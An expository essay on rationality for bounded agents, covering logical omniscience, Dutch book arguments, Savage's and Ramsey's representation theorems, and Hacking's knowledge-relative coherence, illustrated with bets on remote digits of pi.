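# Rationality for bounded agents as a constraint on behaviour, and the link between their degrees of belief and their choices

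## Degrees of belief, coherence, and agents who cannot work everything out

Bounded rationality is rationality for agents with limited time, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as part of a campaign against "economic man", the agent in economic models who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a theory of choice that fit the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Others have since used the term for models of human error, among other things. Habryka and Demski, in *Bounded Rationality*, reserve it for "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality". On their view, an account of a bounded agent should explain why its conduct is in some sense the best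 such an agent can do.

Nobody seriously doubts that people are bounded. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, philosophers disagree about how much that fact should shape their theories, including theories of how agents ought to reason.

The classical theory covers both belief and choice. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a claim. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's degrees of belief. For example, if an agent values money euro for euro, a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to ⅔, the expected utility falls to 0, so the agent should prefer the original gamble.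 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

Degrees of belief have consistency conditions of their own, the axioms of probability. Write P(A) for the degree of belief in A:

- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

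An agent whose degrees of belief obey these axioms is coherent. Since "A or not A" is a logical truth, P(A) and P(not A) must add up to 1. And if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). B can be true with or without A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. Most of the problems discussed below come from this second rule.

### A book against 0.6 and 0.6

An agent might have a degree of belief of 0.6 that the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi is 1 and also 0.6 that it is 0, perhaps because the two questions came up on different days. These claims are negations of each other, since a binary digit is either 0 or 1.

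The traditional argument that something has gone wrong uses betting tickets. A ticket on a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with degree of belief 0.6 in a claim regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket on it. So this agent will buy a ticket on 1 and a ticket on 0 for 60 cents each, spending $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. If both degrees of belief were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect the dollar.

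A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Each bet is acceptable to the agent, but together they guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing and Bruno de Finetti built on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that betting prices that violate the axioms always allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that prices that obey the axioms allow no such set, given some restrictions on the bets.

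The theorem does not imply that incoherent people will go broke, since they can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A bookmaker who took the other side of the two tickets would give the agent a certain gain of 20 cents. Whether betting prices measure belief at all is also disputed. Despite these points, the agent's prices for the two tickets are inconsistent with each other, and one can show this without knowing anything about pi.

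### Why the axioms imply logical omniscience

Moving both degrees of belief to 0.5 makes them add up to 1. This repair would be enough for a coin toss, but not for a digit of pi.

Suppose that the digit is 1. Its value follows from the definition of pi, so it could not have been anything else, and every claim implies that the digit is 1, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. By the rule derived above, P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the digit is 1). The left side is 1, so the right side must be 1. If the digit is 0, the same reasoning requires the agent to be certain that it is not 1. An agent who answers 0.5 is therefore incoherent, even if the answer sounds sensible. A coherent agent must be logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give this argument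 for the 87,653rd decimal digit and trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

The second axiom could be weakened to cover only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic. An agent could then be uncertain about a digit of pi, because propositional logic does not analyse the content of arithmetical claims. The agent must still recognise every tautology, however, and a truth table for a formula with 100 sentence letters has about 10³⁰ rows. The weaker axiom also gives up some of the protection against sure loss that made coherence attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F then something has F". This is not a tautology in the narrow sense, so an agent can doubt it without violating the weaker axiom, yet anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. Ruling out every sure loss means strengthening the axiom again,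 which would again require the agent to be certain of the digits of pi.

So there is a Dutch book against 0.5 too. A bookmaker who knows that the digit is 1 buys a ticket on 1 from the agent for 50 cents and collects a dollar. But this bookmaker has to know the digit, whereas the one who exploited 0.6 and 0.6 only had to know that a digit cannot be both 0 and 1. Both agents violate the axioms, but it is hard to believe that they are making the same mistake.

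Picking an extreme value makes the agent coherent on this one claim but saves it no money on average. Suppose the agent must post a price, and an opponent who knows the digit then chooses which side to take. At a price of 50 cents, the agent is certain to lose 50 cents. At a price of zero or a dollar, it loses nothing if its guess is right and a dollar if its guess is wrong. If its guesses are no better than coin tosses, it also loses 50 cents on average.

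### Savage's digit, and questions that are worse

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* is a classic statement of the theory, raised the difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make "allowances within it for the cost of thinking" or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. He suspected that it would but could not demonstrate it.

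*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a numerical example of such a choice. One option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi, which is either 1 or 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under the classical theory, the agent should calculate the digit, take the first option if it is 1, and take the sure 0.6 otherwise. This is correct but useless in practice. The intuitive answer is to take the 0.6, on the assumption that nobody with realistic resources can predict such digits better than chance. An expected utility calculation seems to support that answer, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 is 0.5, which is less than 0.6. But the calculation uses a degree of belief of 0.5 that the digit is 1, which the axioms forbid.

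If the choice were repeated with a fresh remote digit each time, and half the digits were 1s, an omniscient agent would collect 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. The agent whose degree of belief stays at 0.5 would always take the sure option and average 0.6. An agent who always bet on the digit would average 0.5. The last two agents both fall short of the ideal, but one plainly acts better than the other, and the classical theory does not account for the difference.

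Several replies keep much of the theory. Good proposed replacing the claim about the digit with a claim about an accomplice who knows the digit and reveals only part of the information, since one can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes the subject of the uncertainty. That seems right, because the bettor wanted to know what to think about pi. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane keep perfect coherence as the standard and measure how far an agent departs from it. Ian Hacking made coherence relative to what the agent knows.

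Savage's phrase about the cost of thinking fits some failures of omniscience better than others. For a digit of pi, an algorithm exists but would need too much time and storage. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* (Yee and Kondo, 2013) reports a computation that took 94 days and 60.2 tebibytes of disk space. Later computations have gone further, but 12.1 trillion is about 10¹³, and the digit in the example is some 10⁸⁷ times further out. Some formulas give a single binary digit without computing the earlier ones, but with the known ones the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

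An agent might instead be asked whether a run of a million sevens ever occurs in the decimal expansion of pi. A search will settle the question if the run exists. If it does not, the search never ends, and no known method is guaranteed to give an answer. In a trivial sense an algorithm exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. But the agent has no way to tell which, so it has no definite amount of computation to weigh against the prize.

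Some families of questions have no algorithm that answers all of them. Suppose a test could determine, for any program, whether it prints the digits of pi forever. Given any program Q, we could write a new program that prints digits of pi, runs one step of Q after each digit, and prints a wrong digit if Q ever halts. The new program prints pi forever exactly when Q never halts, so the test would also determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Logical truth in general also has no decision procedure. Even with unlimited time, an agent could not answer every question in these families, but someone might still offer it a bet on one.

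### Ideals and standards that an agent can meet

Abram Demski distinguishes two ways to read the classical arguments. On the first, they describe an idealised model that bounded agents cannot match. Demski borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to a Carnot engine, the thermodynamically perfect engine that nobody can build and that sets the upper limit for every real one. On the second, they supply principles that an agent accepts and follows. Demski wants theories of the second sort, with standards that bounded agents can *fully* satisfy, and points to computer science as an example. An optimal sorting algorithm is one whose running time grows as slowly as possible with the length of the list, and programmers have several such algorithms.

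The natural defence of the unreachable ideal is that agents should get as close to it as they can. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, calls this the Bayesian Approximation Thesis. One of Demski's two objections to relying on it is that an agent that cannot compute the ideal behaviour cannot in general compute its distance from that behaviour either. If the agent has a degree of belief of 0.6 that the digit is 1, it is off by 0.4 if the digit is 1 and by 0.6 if it is not, and it would have to work out the digit to know which.

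The other objection is that an agent who adopts only part of an ideal policy can end up worse off than before. In the choice between the digit and the sure 0.6, the omniscient agent is always certain of the digit, and this certainty is useful only because the agent has computed the digit. Suppose a bounded agent instead tosses a coin and becomes certain of whatever digit the coin indicates. Half the time it is sure of a 1 and takes the digit, which averages 0.5. The other half, it is sure of a 0 and takes the 0.6. It therefore averages 0.55, less than the 0.6 it would have received if it had kept its degree of belief at 0.5.

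A defender of approximation can answer that a good measure of distance would give the agent no reason to toss the coin. That is true of some measures. By squared difference, a degree of belief of 0.5 is always 0.25 from the truth, while the coin-tosser's degree of belief is 0 or 1 and its distance from the truth averages 0.5. By plain difference, the average distance is 0.5 for both. So whether to toss the coin depends on the measure, and the agent needs a reason to prefer one.

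Daoust adds a problem that no choice of measure removes. Comparing an agent with its ideal counterpart requires giving the counterpart the same information. But a person can learn "I have violated a requirement of rationality", for instance after falling for a probability puzzle, and may sensibly respond by deferring to others on such problems. A perfectly rational agent cannot know this about itself, because it would be false, so the person has no ideal counterpart to approximate. Daoust allows that the axioms of probability might escape this objection, since they do not depend on the agent's evidence. The objection applies to requirements on how beliefs should respond to evidence.

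A more modest defence abandons the claim that the standard offers guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, used to evaluate judgments, from a prescription for making them. Peano's axioms, for example, are the standard for arithmetic, but nobody would teach them to a child to improve the child's sums. The distinction is fair up to a point. A child can meet the arithmetical standard when adding 7 and 5, and a teacher can check the answer, but nobody can meet the standard or check an answer for the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of pi.

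One way to find attainable standards is to constrain what an agent does, rather than how its beliefs fit together, which is the concern of coherence. A behavioural constraint is a condition of rationality on the agent's choices, bets, estimates or results. The Dutch book theorem makes the two kinds of standard nearly equivalent when the bookmaker knows all of mathematics, but they can differ when the bookmaker is more limited. An agent that assigns 0.6 to a claim about the digits and 0.6 to its negation loses to any bookmaker who can add. If it assigns 0.5 to each, it is safe from every bookmaker who cannot predict the digits, though it is still incoherent.

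Garrabrant and colleagues build on this idea. Very roughly, they require that a trading strategy that risks only a limited amount cannot make unbounded profits from the agent's prices, if the strategy is computable in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem). Oesterheld and colleagues state a condition directly on choices: the agent must keep testing efficiently computable recommendations whose promised reward is higher than it expects to get, and must follow those that deliver that reward. Both groups prove that a computable agent can meet their condition. This needs proof because a constraint that concerns only results can still be impossible for a bounded agent to meet. For example, no bounded agent can comply with "Never lose a bet on a digit of pi".

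These guarantees, however, concern only the long run. By the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi if they are unpredictable in the relevant sense, but it need not do so on the first such digit. Clifton and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubt that any notion of "good performance" for heuristics both respects an agent's ultimate goals and gives much guidance on its own. Someone who faces Savage's bet only once has reason to share this doubt, because a long-run guarantee does not settle how to make a single bet.

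## Reading degrees of belief from choices

The Dutch book against 0.6 and 0.6 assumed that an agent who believes a claim to degree 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a dollar ticket on it. *Probabilism*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes on decision theory, gives the usual reason, using a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the agent's degree of belief in rain is x, the expected payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, so £x is the most the agent should pay. We can therefore measure the agent's degree of belief by finding the highest price, in pounds, that they will pay for the bet.

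De Finetti turned this measurement into a definition. A person's probability for an event is the price at which the person would either buy or sell the bet, with the opponent free to choose which. Someone who only had to buy could quote a low price and hope for a bargain. He later favoured a method without an opponent, in which the person states a number x and receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. For someone with degree of belief p, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on x, so the best number to state is p. Both methods replace a private feeling of confidence with observable behaviour.

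They also both deal in money, and assume that its utility is proportional to the amount. Ramsey had already objected to this in 1926. He thought betting odds too inexact a measure, because an extra pound matters less to the rich and because some people like gambling and others don't. His own method needs only preferences, and it begins with a proposition that is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care in itself whether it is true. The fall of a coin will usually do. Suppose the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". Writing p for the degree of belief in heads and U for utility,

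p·U(A) + (1 − p)·U(B) = p·U(B) + (1 − p)·U(A),

and so (2p − 1)(U(A) − U(B)) = 0. Since the agent does not value A and B equally, p must be ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out this step.

The observer can then use the coin to measure utilities. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a coin toss between A and B, that outcome's utility is halfway between theirs, and further halvings fill in the scale. With this scale, the observer can measure the agent's degree of belief in any other claim. If A has utility 100 and B has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between "A if the claim is true, B otherwise" and a sure outcome of utility 60, the degree of belief is 0.6. Ramsey also sketched a proof that preferences of the right kind make these measurements possible. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the resulting theorem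 "somewhat incomplete" and replaces it with one that does not need ethically neutral propositions.

### Savage's theorem

Most later writers discuss Savage's 1954 version. Its states are complete ways the world might be, and its consequences are what may happen to the agent. An event is a set of states. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. *Savage's Theory* (Mayo-Wilson 2013) gives the example of answering "true" to a quiz question, an act that yields a right answer in the states where the statement is true and a wrong answer in the others.

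This setup requires the agent to know what every act leads to in every state. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette. He solved this by dividing the states more finely. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either does or does not spoil an omelette. This gives four states, and in each the cook knows the result of every act.

Savage then defined "more probable" by preference. In Mayo-Wilson's example, an agent who prefers a doughnut to celery for breakfast chooses between two options. The first gives the agent a doughnut if the euro is worth less than the dollar next year, the second gives a doughnut if Americans get fatter on average, and both give celery otherwise. An agent who prefers the second option counts Americans getting fatter as the more probable event. The method needs no bookmaker, and because both options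 have the same two prizes, it doesn't matter how utility varies with money. Savage wanted people to judge his notion "by the contribution it makes to the theory of decision", not as an analysis of the ordinary word "probable". He doubted that asking someone which event felt more probable would reveal anything except how that person talks.

His postulates for rational preference require the agent to rank all acts, and the ranking must be transitive. When two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences must not affect which act the agent prefers. The agent must rank consequences the same way whatever event occurs, and its choice of which event to stake a prize on must not depend on the prize. Other postulates are more technical, such as one that guarantees a fine enough division of the states. Mayo-Wilson remarks that the list is longer and less obvious than the advice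 to avoid sure losses.

Savage proved from these postulates that there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique except for its zero point and unit, such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility by P and u. This is a representation theorem, which shows that preferences with a certain structure match a certain formula. P is unique only on the assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility and that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Without those two assumptions, many other probability functions reproduce the same preferences.

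### Prices that differ from beliefs

The simple betting method can give the wrong degrees of belief even for a perfectly coherent agent. Suppose an agent has $100, its utility is the square root of its wealth, and it believes to degree ½ that a coin will land heads. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If it buys the ticket for q dollars, it ends up with 200 − q dollars on heads and 100 − q on tails. It should buy as long as its expected utility, ½√(200 − q) + ½√(100 − q), is at least its present utility, √100. The highest price it should pay is therefore $43.75, since ½ × 12.5 + ½ × 7.5 = 10. An observer who equates price with belief will conclude that the agent believes in heads to degree 0.4375. The same test for tails also gives 0.4375. These sum to less than 1, so the agent looks incoherent, although its low prices are due only to caution with money.

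De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small, which works well for this problem. If the ticket pays only $1, the limit rises to about 49.94 cents. But small stakes make other motives relatively more important. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong will pay nothing for a ticket on either rain or dry weather, and someone who enjoys gambling may pay too much for both. Savage's comparison is less vulnerable to these motives because both options are gambles, although a strict opponent of gambling will refuse to make the comparison.

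A bet can also affect the event it is about. Someone who expects to sleep well tonight might accept a large bet on it and then lie awake worrying about the money. A runner who bets on finishing a marathon has one more reason to finish. The price then reflects what the agent expects to happen if it bets, which may differ from what it expects otherwise. This makes degrees of belief about one's own choices especially hard to measure. The price also depends on whether the agent expects anyone to find out the result, since an unsettled bet pays nothing.

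Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that no refinement of the betting method will turn it into an account of what belief is, and they extend the argument to preference-based accounts in general. One of their cases is a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. He may think rain more likely than not, but he does not care whether he gets wet. If a degree of belief were just a disposition to bet or to prefer some acts to others, he would have none.

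A defender can appeal to how the monk would choose if he did care about money, but he would then be a rather different person and might have a different opinion about the rain. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive concept, understood through its place in our theories of rational belief and decision rather than defined in simpler terms. A method of measurement that failed only for someone as unusual as the monk would still be very useful, but one such case is a sufficient objection to a definition.

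### Other beliefs behind the same choices

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that P need not describe what an agent believes, even if the agent has none of these quirks and its preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

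Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who at first maximises expected utility perfectly. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences among acts unchanged. He is now confident that one course of action will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields the old Holmes's probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Savage's proof does not rule out such a state, though facts about psychology might.

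Lyle Zynda had given a more mathematical version of the problem in 2000. Take Savage's P and define a new function b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. Even after a change of scale, b is not a probability function. If P(rain) is ⅓, then b(rain) is 4 and b(no rain) is 7, which add up to 11, but b(rain or no rain) is 10. Suppose an agent really has the degrees of belief b, and decides by subtracting 1 from its belief in each state before using it as a weight on utility. A ticket that pays 1 unit of utility if it rains then scores 3 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 3, and a sure payment of ⅓ of a unit scores 3 × ⅓ + 6 × ⅓ = 3. An expected utility maximiser whose degree of belief in rain is ⅓ is also indifferent between these options. The new scores are always 9 times the old expected utilities, so the two agents have the same preferences, and an observer cannot tell them apart from their choices alone.

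One argument that rational agents must have coherent beliefs starts from the premise that their preferences ought to satisfy Savage's postulates. Savage's theorem shows that such preferences match those of a coherent maximiser of expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the agent ought to *be* one. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones who prefers to pour a single malt down the sink, even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If his preferences as a whole match those of some more puritanical maximiser, he has broken none of the postulates.

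David Christensen tried to repair the argument by adding a norm that anyone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on B. Under this norm, Holmes would be irrational, but the norm constrains only the order of an agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg note that the function 1/(1 − P) − 2 ranks events in the same order as the probability P. Its value is −1 when P is 0, 0 when P is ½ and 8 when P is 0.9. An agent whose degrees of belief are given by this function can therefore satisfy Christensen's norm while violating all the axioms of probability.

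Zynda concluded that such functions are different notations for one state of mind, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that only the order is real. On this view, it is true or false that Ann thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it *much* more likely, or that she is more confident of rain than Bob is. Meacham and Weisberg reply that people would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would think longer if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain the difference in hesitation. However, this reply uses evidence that Savage did not allow himself, since he considered only which option the agent takes.

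### A dollar in the rain

The uniqueness of P also depends on the assumption that each consequence has the same utility in every state. A ticket that pays a million pounds if the world ends tomorrow is worth nothing even to someone who is sure that the world will end, because the money would be useless. The assumption can also fail in less extreme cases, where the failure is harder to notice.

Suppose Ann believes to degree ⅓ that it will rain. She needs taxis when it rains, so a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to her in the rain and 1 unit otherwise. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has an expected utility of ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry has an expected utility of ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. She is therefore indifferent between them, and by Savage's definition she counts rain and dry weather as equally probable.

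Ann believes in rain to degree ⅓ and values a dollar at 2 units if it rains and 1 unit if it does not. Bob believes in rain to degree ½ and values a dollar at 1 unit in any weather. For a bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y if it does not, Ann's expected utility is ⅓ × 2x + ⅔ × y = ⅔(x + y), and Bob's is ½(x + y). Ann's expected utility is always 4/3 of Bob's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. Each will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Someone who believed in rain to degree 1/100 but valued money 99 times as much in rain as in dry weather would bet in the same way. Any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same bets, given suitable values for money in each state.

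Savage's postulates exclude some agents whose values depend on the state, such as one who prefers ice cream to soup in the sun and soup to ice cream in the rain. They do not exclude Ann, who prefers more money to less in any weather. Describing her consequences more fully, as "a dollar when taxis are needed" and "a dollar when they are not", does not seem to solve the problem, because Savage's method uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. A constant act would have to give Ann "a dollar when taxis are needed" even on a day when they are not, and it is hard to see how anyone could receive that.

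It may also be unclear which prizes to treat as constant in value. If a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 200 yen if it does not, an agent who values dollars equally whatever the weather, and believes in rain to degree ½, will value a one-yen ticket on rain twice as much as a one-yen ticket on dry weather. An observer who assumes that yen have constant value will infer a degree of belief of ⅔. Savage had noticed a problem that he blamed on the simplified "small world" in which theorists set up a decision. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) show in *State-dependent utilities* that it is another case of two equivalent representations that treat different acts as constant.

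Schervish and his co-authors also prove that one can recover a unique utility function without assuming any prize of constant value. Their method uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, one might ask Ann whether, if a fair coin decided the weather, she would rather receive a dollar if it rained or if it stayed dry. She would choose rain and Bob would be indifferent, so the choice would distinguish Ann from Bob. But nobody can offer Ann this choice. Ramsey imagined an experimenter whom the subject believed to have "the power of the Almighty", but in practice the observer has to rely on what Ann says she would do, which Savage had wanted to avoid.

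### Using evidence besides choices

A common reply to all these cases is that choices were meant to be only part of the evidence for degrees of belief. On a functionalist view, which David Lewis developed in the 1970s, a degree of belief is a state that evidence typically produces and that typically combines with desires to produce action. We find out what someone believes by looking for the beliefs and desires that best explain their choices, given what they have seen and heard and whatever else we know. If Ann and Bob have both read a forecast that gives rain a chance of ⅓, and Ann has complained about taxi fares, it is sensible to ascribe to her a degree of belief of ⅓ in rain.

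An observer who saw only their bets could not tell Ann and Bob apart by watching them respond to new evidence. Ann's odds on rain are 1 to 2 and Bob's are 1 to 1. Suppose the barometer falls, and both think this twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Each should then double the odds on rain, so Ann's become 1 to 1 and Bob's 2 to 1. Because money is worth twice as much to Ann in the rain, she now bets as if her odds were 2 to 1, the same as Bob. The observer can tell them apart by using the forecast and assuming that they believe forecasts.

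The functionalist has a similar answer to Zynda. A rule that begins by subtracting 1 from every degree of belief looks like expected utility with an unnecessary step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that Savage's theorem leaves room for other accounts of the agent's psychology, but hold that inference to the best explanation favours the expected utility representation. *Realism and representations in decision theory* also denies that all representations of the same preferences, including those with non-additive beliefs or state-dependent utilities, are psychologically equivalent.

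This is a good reply for an agent who satisfies Savage's postulates, but it is less helpful for real people. According to Meacham and Weisberg, psychologists have models that predict human choices better than expected utility does, such as cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give distorted weights to probabilities. One of these models may therefore best explain people's choices. One could limit the claim to people who satisfy the postulates, but there is little evidence about them. If one instead defines "degree of belief" as whatever Savage's theorem yields, then everyone who has degrees of belief maximises expected utility by definition, and the advice to do so is empty.

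Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, prefers to start with an argument for coherent beliefs that appeals only to their closeness to the truth, and then use those beliefs to derive norms for preference. This avoids reading beliefs from choices, but an observer still needs some kind of evidence to know what a particular agent believes.

### Offers that start a calculation

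For bounded agents, there may be no single set of degrees of belief to find. Schwarz discusses an example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather have £1,000 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is green, but would also rather have £1,000 if it is green or blue than if it is red or blue. If they simply want the money, the first preference implies P(red) > P(green). The second implies P(green) > P(red), because blue counts equally on both sides, so no degrees of belief satisfy both conditions.

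Schwarz suggests that people who prefer bets with known chances may be saving effort. When they know the proportion of winning balls, they do not have to work out how likely a win is. Their choices can then fit expected utility theory if we add a preference for known chances to their utilities. But an observer who wants to infer their beliefs from their choices now has to know how they save effort in thinking.

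Different ways of measuring people's beliefs and values can also give different results. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people who choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win often put a higher price on the second bet. Prices and choices were supposed to reflect the same beliefs and values. Meacham and Weisberg add the example of a shopper who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The shopper may value savings in proportion to the bill, but if we count every oddity of choice as a feature of utility, utility becomes whatever belief doesn't explain about choices.

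Choices that fit a belief may have some other cause. Schwarz repeats the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that a fielder can get to where a ball will land without computing its trajectory, by moving so as to keep the angle to the ball within a certain range. Someone who looked only at where the fielder ran might conclude that the fielder had a precise belief about the landing point, rather than just a rule about angles.

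The wording of an offer raises a difficulty for Savage's definition of an act. A dollar bet on "it will rain or it won't" pays a dollar in every state, and so does a dollar bet on the claim that set theory entails the fundamental theorem of calculus. As Mayo-Wilson points out, the two bets are therefore the same act in Savage's framework, and an agent cannot prefer one to the other. But a real agent may well pay a dollar for the first and only 60 cents for the second. Finer states helped in the cook's case but do not help here, because the mathematical claim is true in every possible state. Some later theories weaken the preference axioms so that agents may treat the two bets differently.

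Finally, an offer may change the belief it is supposed to measure. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Most people will fail, although all they have to do is say "181 and 457". If they are instead offered a bet on the claim that 181 × 457 = 82,717, and given a few minutes, most will do the multiplication and become nearly certain. The price they will pay for the bet then shows what they believe after the calculation, but it is poor evidence of what they believed before, when they may never have considered the question.

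Ramsey noticed that proposing a bet may change a person's opinion, and compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs it. A physicist can reduce the disturbance by using a smaller charge. An experimenter can similarly offer a prize too small to make the calculation worth doing, but then the agent may not bother to think about its price either. A deadline prevents long calculations, but the price will depend on the deadline. An agent might offer 60 cents for a dollar ticket on the product after ten seconds and 99 cents after two minutes, and there is no more reason to call one of these prices its degree of belief than the other.

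## Hacking's coherence relative to what the agent knows

An agent might offer 60 cents for a ticket on 181 × 457 = 82,717 after ten seconds, then 99 cents after two minutes, having learned something in between. On Ian Hacking's theory, both prices can be coherent, each relative to what the agent knew when quoting it. Hacking published the theory in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, in reply to Savage's question about a remote digit of pi.

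The theory starts from how people settle bets. In principle, a ticket on a claim pays if the claim is true, but in practice it pays only when somebody finds out that the claim is true. This difference hardly matters for a football match but matters a great deal for a remote digit of pi. Any wrong value for the digit is logically impossible, but a bookmaker who cannot compute the digit cannot profit from that.

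Hacking therefore takes "possible" to mean "not known by the agent to be false". With this meaning, the axioms become:

- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if the agent knows that A is true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the agent knows that A and B are not both true.

Incoherence is also relative to what the agent knows, so an agent is incoherent only if an opponent who knows no more than it does can be assured of winning against it. The corresponding theorem is that degrees of belief give such an opponent an assured win exactly when they violate the restated axioms.

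Under Hacking's definition, the agent that bets on a binary digit of pi with a degree of belief of 0.6 in both 0 and 1 is incoherent, because it knows that the digit cannot be both. The agent with 0.5 in each is coherent, because it does not know the digit.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using their measure of how far an agent departs from classical coherence as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics. Such a measure must be chosen carefully to distinguish these two agents. Suppose the digit is 1, and a bookmaker who knows this buys a ticket on 1 from each agent and sells each a ticket on 0. One agent receives 50 cents and pays 50 cents, and the other receives and pays 60 cents. Each then owes a dollar on the ticket it sold. Both lose exactly a dollar, so a measure based only on the total loss would rate them equally incoherent.

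Hacking also listed stronger and weaker theories, whose demands depend on what they assume about knowledge. If agents know every logical truth, "possible" means logically possible and the result is the classical theory. A weaker assumption is that they know whatever follows by one simple step from what they know, such as Q from P and "if P then Q". But a chain of simple steps can reach every logical consequence, at least in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), as Dogramaci (2018) points out in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. An agent who never missed a simple step would therefore be logically omniscient. To avoid this, a theory has to allow that someone may know P and "if P then Q" without having inferred Q.

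### Learning by ruling out possibilities

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's idea using what he calls personally possible worlds. A world makes every claim the agent has an opinion about either true or false. It is personally possible if the agent has not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. Hacking defined possibility in terms of knowledge, but Pettigrew prefers a definition that does not require knowledge to exist over and above degrees of belief.

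Pettigrew's rule, Personal Probabilism, says that an agent's degrees of belief must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the personally possible worlds, which are the worlds the agent has not ruled out. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. By a theorem of de Finetti's, an agent who breaks this rule will accept bets that together lose money in every personally possible world. The rule can also be defended without betting, because for any degrees of belief that break it, some others are closer to the truth in every one of those worlds, on a wide class of measures of closeness.

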